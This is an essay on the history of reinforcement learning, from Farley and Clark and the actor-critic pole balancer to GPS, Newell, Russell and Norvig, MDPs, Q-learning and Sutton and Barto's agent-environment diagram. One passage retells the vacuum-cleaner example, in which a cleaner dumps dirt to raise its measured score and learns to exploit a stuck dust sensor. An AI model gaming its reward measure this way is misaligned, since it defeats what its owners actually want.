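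By the early 1960s, researchers had built machines that learned from evaluation. They had also named the main obstacle and found a good way around it. Sutton and Barto think the field stalled anyway, partly because researchers switched from evaluative to instructive feedback without noticing.

Their earliest example is Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who in 1954 used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned by trial and error. Its units behaved much like the pleasure-seeking neurons that Klopf later proposed. Near the end of their 1954 paper, however, Farley and Clark hoped for "systems which effect classification and generalizations", and their 1955 paper dealt only with these. A network can learn to classify patterns from labelled examples, without trial and error.

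A stronger example comes from Widrow and Marcian Hoff, whose 1960 learning rule for a simple artificial neuron is still in use:

change in weight = step size × (desired output − actual output) × input

The rule works only if someone supplies the desired output. Yet Widrow and Hoff compared it to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation with the structure of the worker". Barto comments that they were describing error correction and calling it trial and error.

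Neither case proves that anyone failed to notice the change. Farley and Clark said they were interested in classification and may simply have preferred the new problem. Widrow and Hoff's description does show confusion, but it is partly right because their rule reaches good weights through repeated adjustment. However, the rule calculates the direction of each adjustment from the desired output, without trying outputs to find out how good they are.

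In their 1981 report, Barto and Sutton called a problem open-loop if a system could solve it without any influence over its next input. Recognising letters is open-loop because the next letter doesn't depend on the answer to the last one, but balancing a pole isn't, because each push changes what the controller has to deal with next. They argued that the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's trainable pattern recogniser, solved only open-loop problems, though many people thought it captured the important features of reinforcement learning. The usual complaint about perceptrons was that they could draw only straight boundaries between classes. Barto and Sutton thought that a perceptron that could draw any boundary would still need an environment that supplied detailed information about the right answer.

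The decline had other causes besides confusion. Their report also describes how most AI researchers turned to manipulating symbols after early neural networks proved disappointing. In 1974 Nils Nilsson, a prominent member of that school, declared that knowing how neurons work was irrelevant to the kind of understanding of intelligence he and his colleagues wanted. Barto adds that many researchers regarded trial and error as a typical "weak method". Both attitudes would have discouraged work on trial-and-error learning even if everybody had understood the difference between evaluation and instruction.

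### How rare was trial and error?

Sutton and Barto write that genuine trial-and-error research became rare in the 1960s and 1970s, but they also list many exceptions. In New Zealand, John Andreae built STeLLA, a system that learned by trial and error and contained a model of its world. He later added an "internal monologue" to help it deal with relevant information it could not observe. It also had a "leakback process" that passed credit back to earlier steps. Few people knew of this work, and it had little influence.

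Learning automata were much better known. They began with the Soviet mathematician M. L. Tsetlin in the 1960s and deal with the problem of the three buttons, in which the same situation keeps recurring. An automaton stores a probability for each action and updates them after each result. In one standard scheme, a success moves the chosen action's probability a tenth of the way towards 1 and shrinks the others in proportion, while a failure changes nothing. If all three buttons start at 0.33 and C succeeds, the probabilities become 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Engineers studied such rules extensively and had enough results for a survey by 1974. But an automaton of this kind only selects actions and doesn't connect them to situations, so it cannot learn that C is right in one situation and A in another.

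Widrow returned to evaluation in 1973. With Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra, he changed his error-correcting rule so that it could learn blackjack from wins and losses, which they called "learning with a critic" as opposed to a teacher. The program treated its own decisions as the correct answers after a win and the opposite decisions as correct after a loss. This works when there are only two options, such as taking another card or not. With three options, a bad result from one does not show which of the other two would have been better. Widrow did not take the idea further.

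Psychologists and economists also had mathematical models of learning from reward. The exceptions support a narrower claim than "rare", namely that trial and error nearly disappeared from AI and neural-network research while other disciplines kept working on parts of it. Hardly anyone studied learners that had to discover good actions, connect them with many situations and cope with delayed rewards all at once.

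The people who tell this history took part in it. Sutton and Barto present it as background to their own work, and the best-known paper of the revival has the same authors as its retrospective, *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*. Anyone can check their quotations from Farley and Clark or Widrow and Hoff. It is harder to establish how widespread the confusion was, and they had a reason to see neglect, because past neglect made their subject new.

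### The Massachusetts project

The University of Massachusetts project began as an assessment of Klopf's hypothesis about neurons. The US Air Force wanted to know whether the hypothesis had scientific merit, and it funded the work from September 1977 to August 1980. Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli, who had founded the university's Cybernetics Center for Systems Neuroscience, directed the project. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton came later as a graduate student. Barto recalls that they had to find out whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing.

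Barto and Sutton expected to find that others had long since studied the kind of learning rule Klopf suggested, but they concluded that it "has not been extensively investigated". In the preface to their textbook, they make the broader claim that the simplest idea, a learning system that wants something and adapts its behaviour to get it, had been "explored only slightly". They date their decision to concentrate on it to late 1979.

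The sponsor had an interest in this verdict, and Klopf, the Air Force's project engineer for the contract, approved the report for publication. Barto and Sutton had also missed relevant work. In 1981, while finishing their next project, they came across a 1977 paper by Ian Witten that already contained the simplest form of the learning rule they were using. The rule was not widely known, though, since two people searching for such work had missed it for years.

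The project also simulated a network that learned to move around a small space using landmarks, without a teacher, and another that learned a model of its surroundings and used it to test actions before taking them. Spinelli was more ambitious in the foreword, calling it highly probable that abilities such as image understanding could be understood only through goal-seeking components. The great advances in image recognition later came from supervised networks that learned from labelled pictures.

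### Balancing the pole again

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, returned to Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing problem. Their simulated controller replaced the single set of records in BOXES with two parts. The actor chose the pushes, and the other part, which they called the adaptive critic after Widrow's term, learned to predict failure. The only reward was still a penalty for failure.

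BOXES learned only when the pole fell, so it learned less often as it improved. The critic avoided this problem by using temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction using a later prediction. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and at 75% on Tuesday. An ordinary learning method stores Monday's forecast until Saturday and then compares it with the weather. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. Sutton later argued that temporal-difference methods need less storage, learn faster and give better predictions. Samuel's program had relied on much the same principle, though Barto and Sutton recognised this only afterwards.

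The 1983 system worked as follows:

1. It divided the situations of cart and pole into 162 boxes, from three ranges of cart position, three of cart speed, six of pole angle and three of the speed at which the pole was turning.
2. In each box, the actor had a weight that favoured left or right. It added some random noise to the weight and pushed in the direction that resulted.
3. The critic had a prediction, p, for each box. A prediction near 0 meant that the pole was safe, and one near −1 meant that it was about to fall.
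4. After each push, the critic calculated the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γ × p(new box) − p(old box). The reward r was −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ was 0.95.
5. If δ was positive, the actor became more likely to repeat its recent pushes in the boxes where it had made them. If δ was negative, it became less likely to. The latest push counted most, and the influence of earlier ones faded by a tenth at each step, so that a push five steps back had 59% of its original influence.
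6. The critic used the same δ to correct its own recent predictions.

Suppose a push takes the pole from a box with a prediction of −0.6 to one with −0.2. BOXES could not learn from this push, but here δ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0.41, so the actor becomes more likely to push that way again. A push in the opposite direction, from −0.2 to −0.6, gives δ = −0.37, which makes the actor less likely to repeat it even though the pole is still standing. If the pole falls from the box at −0.6, the prediction for what follows is zero and δ = −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. If the critic had already put that box at −1, δ would be zero and the system would learn nothing from the fall, because the pushes that led there would already have been penalized.

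The system balanced the pole for more than 60,000 time steps, or twenty minutes of simulated time, before the end of its hundredth trial. BOXES had taken about 600 trials to reach a similar number of steps in Michie and Chambers's own simulation. The two setups differed, so the figures show only roughly how much the critic helped. But the system also outperformed BOXES when Barto and colleagues ran them side by side.

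All of this work was done in simulation. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) tried the same controller on a physical pendulum, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. The controller's performance improved as it learned.

The 162 boxes helped considerably. People had chosen them, and each had its own weight and prediction, so the system never had to work out which situations were alike. Anderson, whose 1986 dissertation the Air Force also supported, later replaced the boxes with neural networks that had to learn which situations were alike. Learning to balance the pole then took about 8,000 trials on average.

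## The agent in classical AI

A learner that has to discover for itself which situations are alike will be slow. Marvin Minsky wrote this about thirty years before Anderson's networks needed their 8,000 trials, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the document that gave artificial intelligence its name. Its four signatories asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten people together for two months. They conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" once somebody had described it precisely enough.

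Minsky wrote that it was not difficult to design a machine that would learn "goal-seeking" behaviour by trial and error, given a criterion of success or failure. But unless the machine could form abstractions from what it sensed, it would progress only by "painfully slow steps". He wanted it to build a model of its environment and try out solutions there before acting. John McCarthy doubted that trial and error on raw sensory data and movements would ever lead to complicated behaviour, and wanted to apply it to conjectures in something like a language. Claude Shannon proposed to develop mathematical environments and brain models that would adapt to them, starting with simple ones and emphasizing the environments.

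Minsky and McCarthy objected to the level at which trial and error operated. Over the next two decades, most AI researchers had programs carry out trial and error on symbols inside the machine, where a mistake wasted only computing time.

### Means and ends

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in about 1957. Many of its ideas came from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) later defined a problem by a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates.

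Take the equation 7X + 3 = 2X + 20. The test is whether a number makes the two sides equal. A poor generator would propose 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and would never find the answer, which isn't a whole number. Means–ends analysis, the method at the centre of GPS, compares the present expression with the form of a solution and chooses an operation that removes a difference:

| Present expression | Difference from "X = a number" | Operation |
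|---|---|---|
| 7X + 3 = 2X + 20 | An X on the right | Subtract 2X from both sides |
| 5X + 3 = 20 | A 3 on the left | Subtract 3 from both sides |
| 5X = 17 | A 5 in front of the X | Divide both sides by 5 |
| X = 3.4 | None | Stop |

Algebra of this kind is unusually easy because each line has only one sensible next move. If there were ten options at each step, six steps would allow a million sequences.

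Often GPS could not yet carry out the operation that would remove a difference, so it set a new goal of meeting the conditions for that operation. Suppose it controlled the can robot and had to move a can from the kitchen to the recycling bin. The difference is the can's location, which carrying would change. The robot has to be next to the can to carry it, so the next difference is the robot's own location, which driving would change. Driving needs a charged battery, so the robot recharges first. GPS would reach this decision without a reward or value function. However, its test can only pass or fail, so it could not weigh two extra cans against the risk of a flat battery.

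Means–ends analysis resembles the negative feedback in a thermostat, which also acts to reduce a difference. But a thermostat's error is a single number with a single remedy, while GPS had to recognise many kinds of difference. Its programmers supplied a table of which operations reduced which differences.

Newell and Simon generalised from such programs to the hypothesis that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns that stand for things, and builds and changes combinations of those patterns. They offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim that evidence could overturn, and part of their case for it was the lack of a serious rival. They did not count behaviourism, the school of psychology that continued Thorndike's work, as a serious rival because nobody had shown that its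 mechanisms were enough for complex tasks.

### Weak methods, strong methods and general principles

Newell and Simon called means–ends analysis and similar techniques "weak methods" because they control the growth of a search but do not prevent it. A problem-solver needs them when it knows too little about a problem to solve it without searching.

Sutton and Barto use the same vocabulary in the first section of their textbook. They write that from the late 1960s many AI researchers presumed there were no general principles of intelligence to discover, only a vast number of special-purpose tricks and facts. They say these researchers called search and learning "weak" methods, and methods based on specific knowledge "strong". Sutton and Barto present RL as part of a swing back towards general principles.

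Some of the evidence supports them. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, recounted that Alan Robinson introduced resolution in 1965, a method of proof that a computer can apply to any problem stated in logic. For about five years researchers thought they had a general reasoning engine, but it proved too weak for hard theorems and for planning a robot's actions. The slogan of the reaction was "uniform procedures will not work".

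Edward Feigenbaum drew a similar lesson from DENDRAL, a program that worked out molecular structures from laboratory data. He concluded that a program's power came mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* also maintained that an intelligent machine must contain the knowledge it needs in an effective form. But researchers can accept that a machine needs a great deal of knowledge and still look for general principles of how it gets and uses that knowledge.

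Newell and Simon fit Sutton and Barto's description badly. Although they wrote that there is no "intelligence principle", just as there is no "vital principle" that explains life, they devoted their lecture to two general laws, that intelligence requires a symbol system and that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. They compared these laws with the cell doctrine in biology. They also reported great interest in mechanisms shared by programs for different tasks. Even the reaction against resolution produced general tools. Planner and Conniver, two of the programming languages that Newell traced to it, had goals, search and pattern matching built in, and Newell and Simon counted both among the descendants of GPS.

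The two pairs of authors also draw the line between weak and strong methods in different places. Newell and Simon contrasted weak methods with linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best mix of quantities under constraints. It needs no branching search, because every step leads towards the solution. Yet it contains no specialist facts and works on any problem of the right form, whether it concerns animal feed or shipping. It is strong because mathematicians understand the structure of such problems.

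The evidence in 1976 on which approach worked was mixed. Newell and Simon named DENDRAL, which relied on chemists' knowledge, and Samuel's checkers player, which relied partly on learning, as the best-known programs that performed at an expert level. They thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess, since grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches and seem to rely on about 50,000 stored patterns. In 1997, however, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, although its builders had also given it plenty of chess knowledge.

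Sutton and Barto's claim is therefore right about the people who built systems like DENDRAL, and their word "many" allows for exceptions, but the claim is wrong about AI as a whole. A more accurate complaint would be that the field had put learning aside. Newell remarked in a footnote to his address that learning had acquired a magical quality in AI, and he left the subject for another time.

### Newell's knowledge level

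Newell's address was mainly about what it means for a system to know something. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electrical circuits up to the symbols in a program, and a programmer can ignore the circuits. Newell proposed another level above the symbols. At this level, the system is an agent with knowledge, goals and a body that can act. One law, the principle of rationality, determines its behaviour. If the agent knows that an action would achieve one of its goals, it selects that action.

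People reason at this level when they expect a friend who knows the way to a restaurant to turn up there. They don't need to know how the friend's brain stores the address. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had also ignored internal structure in 1943, but they described only inputs and outputs, whereas Newell attributed knowledge and goals to a system to predict its outputs. He considered this level as real as any other, though he expected it to predict behaviour only approximately.

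His principle does not define a best action. If several actions achieve a goal, all of them are acceptable, and if the agent has two goals, it prefers actions that achieve both. Suppose the can robot's battery is low and its goals are to get a can and avoid a rescue. Waiting is certain to bring a can and avoids a rescue. Searching may bring cans but risks a rescue, and recharging avoids a rescue but brings no can right away. Only waiting achieves both goals, so the robot waits, and because its battery stays low, it keeps waiting. With a discount rate of 0.9, a robot that waits forever has a return of 10, compared with 15.25 for one that recharges and goes back to work. If the robot looks further ahead, it will know that recharging also leads to cans. The principle then allows both waiting and recharging but provides no reason to prefer recharging.

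Newell was aware of such gaps. Ranking goals by preference and using expected values for uncertain outcomes would close some of them, but he held that no extension of the principle would settle every case. He also rejected closing the gaps with a utility function that ranks every possible outcome. In his view, it would settle every choice only because somebody had already written the choices into it. Knowledge of the task would no longer connect actions with goals, which he thought "abandons the enterprise".

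RL has a reasonable answer to Newell. The designer of the can robot specifies a reward for each of seven outcomes but no choices. The decision to recharge follows, by the Bellman equation, from those rewards and the probabilities in the table, so the values do depend on knowledge of the task. Newell's objection applies better to a designer who keeps adjusting the rewards until the agent behaves as the designer intended from the start.

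In the notes to their third chapter, Sutton and Barto say that MDPs are only weakly linked to the problems AI traditionally studied, and that they allow more general goals and uncertainty. This is historically fair, because MDPs came from the theory of optimal control, but the mathematical link is closer. Any problem of the kind GPS was designed to solve is an MDP in which every action has a deterministic result and every step gives a reward of −1 until the goal is reached, so the best policy follows the shortest solution.

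### The agent function and the agent program

By the 1990s the agent had become the organising idea of a textbook, which defined it much less strictly than Newell had. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their book, Russell and Norvig (1995) count anything as an agent if it can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The definition doesn't mention knowledge or goals. Even a clock is a degenerate agent, one that usually does the right thing without perceiving anything. Newell claimed to describe a real level of nature, but Russell and Norvig offer the agent as a tool for analysing systems and warn against using it to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

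What an agent does can depend only on what it has perceived so far. In principle, then, a table could describe it completely, with one row for each possible history of percepts and the action that follows. This is the agent function. In the notation of later editions it is

f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A is the set of actions. The agent program is the code that runs on a particular machine and produces those actions.

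The can robot perceives only "high" or "low", but it can have 2,046 different histories of one to ten steps, and its agent function has a row for each. A one-line program can produce the action in every row by recharging if the latest percept is "low" and searching otherwise. Another program could store all the rows, and a third could solve the Bellman equation again at every step. Someone watching the robot's choices could not tell which program it was running.

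For larger tasks, the choice of program determines whether the agent can be built at all. Russell and Norvig estimated that a complete table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with 155 digits. Such a table would contain the right moves, but nobody could build it, and a learning program could never finish filling it in.

An RL policy is an agent function that takes the present state as input instead of the full percept history, since the state of an MDP already covers the relevant history. Russell and Norvig's agent program receives one percept at a time and has to store whatever it will need later, because they did not assume that the environment would supply such a state.

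Russell and Norvig called an agent rational if it chooses the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given its percepts, its built-in knowledge and the available actions. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a door falling off an airliner was rational but unlucky. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking is irrational even if he has seen no lorry, because he could have improved his prospects by looking first.

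### Thinking time, reflexes and conversation

That definition ignores how long the agent takes to think. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by looking for the best program instead of the best actions:

best program = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here V is the expected score of program l when it runs on machine M in environment E. An agent that runs the program with the highest V is bounded optimal.

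Suppose that letters pass a sorting machine at one per second. One program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds per letter, so it misses every other letter and correctly sorts an average of 49.5 out of 100. A faster but less accurate program takes half a second per letter, reads 95% correctly and sorts 95. On a machine four times as fast, the more accurate program keeps up and sorts 99. The right way for an agent to act therefore depends partly on the machine it runs on. An MDP leaves out this machine, and recent formal models of agents try to include it.

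Rodney Brooks attacked a different assumption, that a robot needs a central store of knowledge. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. Herbert, a robot from his group at MIT, collected empty drink cans from people's desks, much like Sutton and Barto's imaginary robot. Sensors on its arm guided the hand until there was a finger on either side of a can. A separate reflex closed the hand whenever something interrupted a beam between the fingers. The arm did not have to signal the hand, because the can itself broke the beam. Herbert worked without a plan or a central model, but it did not learn its skills, because people had designed each reflex.

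Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's survey *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (1995) defines an agent in the weak sense as a system that operates without direct human control, responds to its surroundings, takes the initiative and communicates with other agents. An agent in the stronger sense also has mental states such as beliefs and intentions. Both definitions require communication but not learning. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot would not qualify, because it communicates with nobody.

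### Learning, knowledge and the judge

Learning mattered more to Russell and Norvig, but they tied it to autonomy rather than rationality. They called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They imagined a clock whose maker foresaw that its owner would fly to Australia and built it to change by six hours at the right moment. The clock would behave successfully, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its maker. The dung beetle has little autonomy. It fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away, it still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

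A rational agent therefore does not have to learn, but an autonomous one does. Learning is the subject of RL, but the field's formal problem can be solved without it, as when the best policy for the can robot was calculated directly from the table.

The traditions also differ, though only in degree, in where an agent's knowledge comes from. Programmers gave GPS its operations, and chemists gave DENDRAL its rules. An RL agent learns from experience, but its designers choose the states, actions and rewards, and the 162 boxes of the pole-balancing system contained much human knowledge. Russell and Norvig recommended giving an agent some initial knowledge as well as the ability to learn, because without any it would have to act at random at first. Evolution similarly gives animals reflexes that keep them alive until they have learned.

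The sharpest disagreement is over who holds the standard of success. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, outside observers choose and apply the performance measure, and the agent program need not contain it. A calculator, for example, finds square roots to fifteen digits without representing how well it is doing. Russell and Norvig considered asking agents to rate themselves but decided against it, partly because people who fail to get something often conclude that they never wanted it.

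In RL the agent receives the standard as a reward at every step. It needs some such feedback to learn by trial and error. A judge who weighs a vacuum cleaner's dirt at the end of each shift and keeps the result private can rank cleaners but cannot teach them. If the agent isn't learning, it makes no difference whether it receives the reward. The return ranked the can robot's policies even though the robot had received no reward, so the return served as a performance measure in Russell and Norvig's sense.

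An outside judge is no protection against a bad measure, as their best-known example shows. If the measure is the amount of dirt collected, a clever cleaner will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In later editions it dumps the dirt it has already collected and collects it again. Suppose a floor holds 100 grams of dirt, which takes half an hour to clean up:

| Cleaner | Dirt collected in eight hours | Time with a clean floor |
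|---|---|---|
| Cleans once and stops | 100 g | 7.5 hours |
| Dumps the dirt and starts again each time | 1,600 g | Almost none |

Russell and Norvig's advice was to measure how clean the floor is, although that is harder than weighing dirt.

An RL designer who rewards the cleaner by the gram gets the same behaviour. RL also adds a source of error. If the cleaner's dust sensor sticks and registers dirt when the bag is empty, the reward still goes up, and the cleaner will learn to repeat whatever made the sensor stick. An outside judge with separate scales would see that the bag was empty.

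The fourth edition, from 2021, still defines AI as the study of agents and describes an agent by a function from percept sequences to actions. It counts deep learning among the ways to represent that function. Russell and Norvig explain that in earlier editions the human designers supplied the objective. The new edition no longer assumes that the objective is fixed and known to the system, which may have to learn what to maximise while remaining uncertain what people want. A cleaner designed this way could treat the weight of the dirt as evidence about its owner's wishes, and consider that the owner might prefer a clean floor. A standard RL agent has no such uncertainty to resolve, because its reward defines its goal.

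## How the agent–environment loop came to organise the textbooks

Reinforcement learning took its formal model from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, where nobody needed the word "agent". Sutton and Barto trace the model to the mid-1950s, when Richard Bellman and others adapted a nineteenth-century theory of mechanics to the problem of controlling a system over time. Bellman introduced the Markov decision process (MDP) in 1957, and three years later Ronald Howard published policy iteration, a method for solving MDPs. One of Howard's examples was a taxi driver who serves three towns. In each town the driver can cruise for passengers or go to a taxi rank, and in two of them can also wait for a radio call.

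### Solving the problem without learning

Policy iteration alternates between two calculations. It works out the value of every state under the current policy, and then switches to any action that would do better by those values. It stops when no switch helps. For the can-collecting robot, with γ at 0.9 and a start from the laziest policy, it goes like this:

| Round | Policy | Value of high battery | Value of low battery | Switch |
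|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always wait | 10 | 10 | Search when high (11 beats 10) |
| 2 | Search when high, wait when low | 13.57 | 10 | Recharge when low (12.21 beats 10) |
| 3 | Search when high, recharge when low | 16.95 | 15.25 | None |

The robot has only six policies, so anyone could test them all. A process with 20 states and three actions in each has about 3.5 billion policies, but policy iteration still usually finishes within a few rounds.

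The method needs the full table of probabilities and rewards, though, and the table grows quickly. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. If the robot had to keep track of ten more quantities, each with ten possible levels, it would have 20 billion states instead of two.

Researchers who built learning machines were slow to see that this mathematics was relevant to their work. In their second edition, Sutton and Barto mainly blame the separation between disciplines with different goals, though they admit they cannot be sure. People also thought of dynamic programming as a calculation to finish in advance, using an accurate model. In its simplest form, the calculation runs backwards in time, whereas a learner has to move forwards. To plan a day that ends at five o'clock, it starts with the value of every possible situation at five, then works out the values at four, then three.

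### From Andreae to Watkins

Sutton and Barto know of no earlier use of MDPs to describe learning machines than a 1969 paper by John Andreae, who built STeLLA. Ian Witten, whose work grew out of Andreae's, experimented with a learning system in 1973 and analysed it as an MDP in 1977. The title of his 1977 paper, *An Adaptive Optimal Controller for Discrete-Time Markov Environments*, uses the engineering term "controller" for the learner and "environments" for what it interacts with. Also in 1977, Paul Werbos proposed approximate solutions to similar problems without mentioning MDPs. Few people took up either idea at the time.

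Chris Watkins's Cambridge thesis of 1989, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, had much more influence. It introduced Q-learning, which stores an estimate, Q, of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward and α (alpha) is a small step size. Suppose the can robot's estimate for recharging on a low battery is 5. On a high battery, its estimates are 10 for searching and 8 for waiting. It recharges, receives a reward of 0 and finds the battery high. This experience suggests a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so with α at 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.4.

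The robot does this without being given any probabilities. If it keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the values that Howard's method would compute from the table. The quantity in square brackets is a temporal-difference error like the one in the pole-balancing system, except that it is calculated as if the robot will take the best available action next.

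The merger gave learning researchers a standard they had lacked, because an MDP defines the best possible performance. Michie could show that MENACE improved, but researchers could now ask whether a method would reach that best performance. The merger also gave them planning. In 1990 Sutton based the theory of his Dyna system partly on Watkins's work. Dyna learns a model of its world while it acts, and uses approximate dynamic programming to plan with that model. Minsky had asked for something similar in the Dartmouth proposal 35 years earlier.

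In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1992) explained the result to control engineers. They divided control problems into regulation and tracking, where a system must follow a reference trajectory, and optimal control, where it must maximise or minimise a measure that need not refer to any trajectory. Engineers already had well-known adaptive methods for regulation and tracking, and RL supplied them for optimal control. "Direct" meant that the learner could improve its behaviour without first building a model of the system. The division is close to Klopf's contrast between regulators and maximisers, in terms an engineer would accept.

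### The diagram

The first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, published in 1998, gave the framework its standard diagram. In chapter 3, a box for the agent sits above a box for the environment. One arrow carries the action from the agent to the environment, and two arrows carry the state and the reward back. The time label on the returning arrows changes from t + 1 to t, which marks the start of the next step.

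Sutton and Barto proposed that "any problem of learning goal-directed behavior can be reduced to three signals". The action represents the agent's choice, the state is the basis for that choice, and the reward defines the goal. They proposed that this holds whatever the agent's senses, memory and control machinery.

Unlike the usual diagram of a thermostat, where an arrow brings in the set point from outside the loop, Sutton and Barto's diagram has no outside input. A designer still has to decide what earns a reward, but the diagram leaves the designer out and shows the goal, in the form of reward, coming from the environment along with the state.

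Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" where engineers would write "controller", "controlled system" (or "plant") and "control signal", because their words are "meaningful to a wider audience". The equations are the same either way, but the words lead readers to expect different things. An engineer designs a controller for a plant that already exists, such as a refinery, and usually knows a lot about it. An agent sounds more like an animal or a person. Russell and Norvig had made "agent" the central word of their AI textbook three years earlier, so the choice brought RL closer to the rest of AI.

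The footnote's new terms, such as "agent" for "controller", broadened the field's audience but added nothing to its account of the thing that acts. If the footnote had kept "controller", Abel and colleagues would have had to propose calling RL the scientific study of controllers, and fewer people would have expected it to explain animals or language models.

Sutton and Barto hedged their claim about the three signals, writing that the framework may not be enough to represent all such problems "usefully", although it had proved widely applicable. They also set an exercise in which students look for clear exceptions. The word "usefully" is important because a clever enough choice of state can turn almost any task into an MDP. If the state is the complete history so far, it includes everything relevant from the past. But in a task that never ends, no complete history occurs twice, so a robot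 that averaged its returns separately for each state would never have more than one return per state.

At least one early reader claimed more for the framework than Sutton and Barto, who had offered it as an abstraction of a learning problem. Kubat (1999), in the *Book reviews* column of *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, wrote that it interprets reality as "a cycle through states, actions and rewards". He was enthusiastic because he was frustrated with the rest of machine learning, which in his view had failed to become a major industry because the world does not come in neat sets of labelled examples. He was already using the book in his seminar.

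### Two editions

The diagram and the footnote survived into the second edition in 2018, but Sutton and Barto renamed chapter 3 *Finite Markov Decision Processes* and tied the loop more closely to the mathematics:

| | 1998 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of chapter 3 | The Reinforcement Learning Problem | Finite Markov Decision Processes |
| Caption of the loop | Interaction "in reinforcement learning" | Interaction "in a Markov decision process" |
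| What reduces to three signals | The reinforcement learning framework | The MDP framework |
| Markov property | A later section of the chapter | Part of the section that introduces the loop |
| Part of the book | "The Problem" | "Tabular Solution Methods" |

The 1998 chapter describes a broad problem first and then adds the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant from the past. In the 2018 chapter, that assumption appears within a page or two of the diagram. Students can therefore see sooner exactly what the theory covers, but they can also more easily conclude that reinforcement learning and solving an MDP are the same thing. Sutton and Barto distinguish the two, calling MDPs an idealised form of the problem in the 2018 chapter and discussing ways to go beyond them in the book's last chapter.

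The minor change of part title suggests how the field had developed. In 1998 the first three chapters defined the problem. Twenty years later Sutton and Barto could treat the problem as settled enough to arrange the book by methods, beginning with those that store a separate value for every state.

### Starting from the whole agent

Both editions contain an argument for the loop that does not depend on MDPs. Sutton and Barto complain that much research deals with a subproblem without asking how it fits into a larger system. Researchers in supervised learning, for example, build systems that classify things, but often do not specify how that ability would be useful. Those in planning often ignore the time it takes to decide, or do not say where the planner's predictions would come from. Sutton and Barto want to start with a complete agent that senses, acts and has a goal. They think researchers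 should still isolate subproblems, but only ones with a clear role in such an agent, even if nobody can yet fill in the rest of it.

A can detector's role matters because the goal of the whole agent determines which detection errors count. Suppose the robot passes 100 objects, ten of which are empty cans. Detector A labels everything "not a can" and is right 90 times. Detector B finds nine of the ten cans but mislabels 18 other objects as cans, so it is right 81 times. A is better by accuracy, the usual measure for the isolated problem, but a robot with A never collects anything. With a reward of 1 for each can and a penalty of c for each wrong object, a robot with B earns 9 − 18c, which is positive as long as c is below 0.5.

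The example supports choosing measures carefully, but it doesn't show that research has to begin with an agent. Image recognition researchers mostly ignored robots and their goals, and made enormous progress that robot builders could use later. Sutton and Barto grant that work on isolated subproblems has produced many useful results. They also set one problem aside in their own book, assuming that some other process, nominally part of the environment, has already turned raw experience into a suitable state, so that they can concentrate on choosing actions.

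The second edition also makes the standard easier to meet. Sutton and Barto say there that a complete agent can be a component of a larger system as well as a whole organism or robot. Their example is a component that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the machine. "Complete" then means that the loop is closed, and a researcher can close it around almost anything by adding a reward. A classifier that earns 1 for each correct label would qualify, although the reward leaves its problem unchanged.

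The argument is better as a guide to choosing problems than as a rule about which problems are legitimate, and Sutton uses it as a guide. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with both men in Communications of the ACM, he described a twelve-step plan for AI research and said he was still on the first step, linear supervised learning. That subproblem is about as isolated as one can be, but he chose it because he thinks later steps towards a full agent depend on it.

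### Textbooks that begin elsewhere

Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis published *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* in 1996, two years before Sutton and Barto's book. They begin with dynamic programming, go on to neural networks and the theory of step-by-step estimation, and then combine them to solve problems too large for Howard's method. In their notation a controller minimises a cost, and a state has a "cost-to-go" instead of a value. Since a cost is a reward with the sign changed, their theorems also apply to maximising reward. They explain early which methods are certain to converge and under what conditions, whereas Sutton and Barto chose not to use a theorem-and-proof format and first explain what the methods are for.

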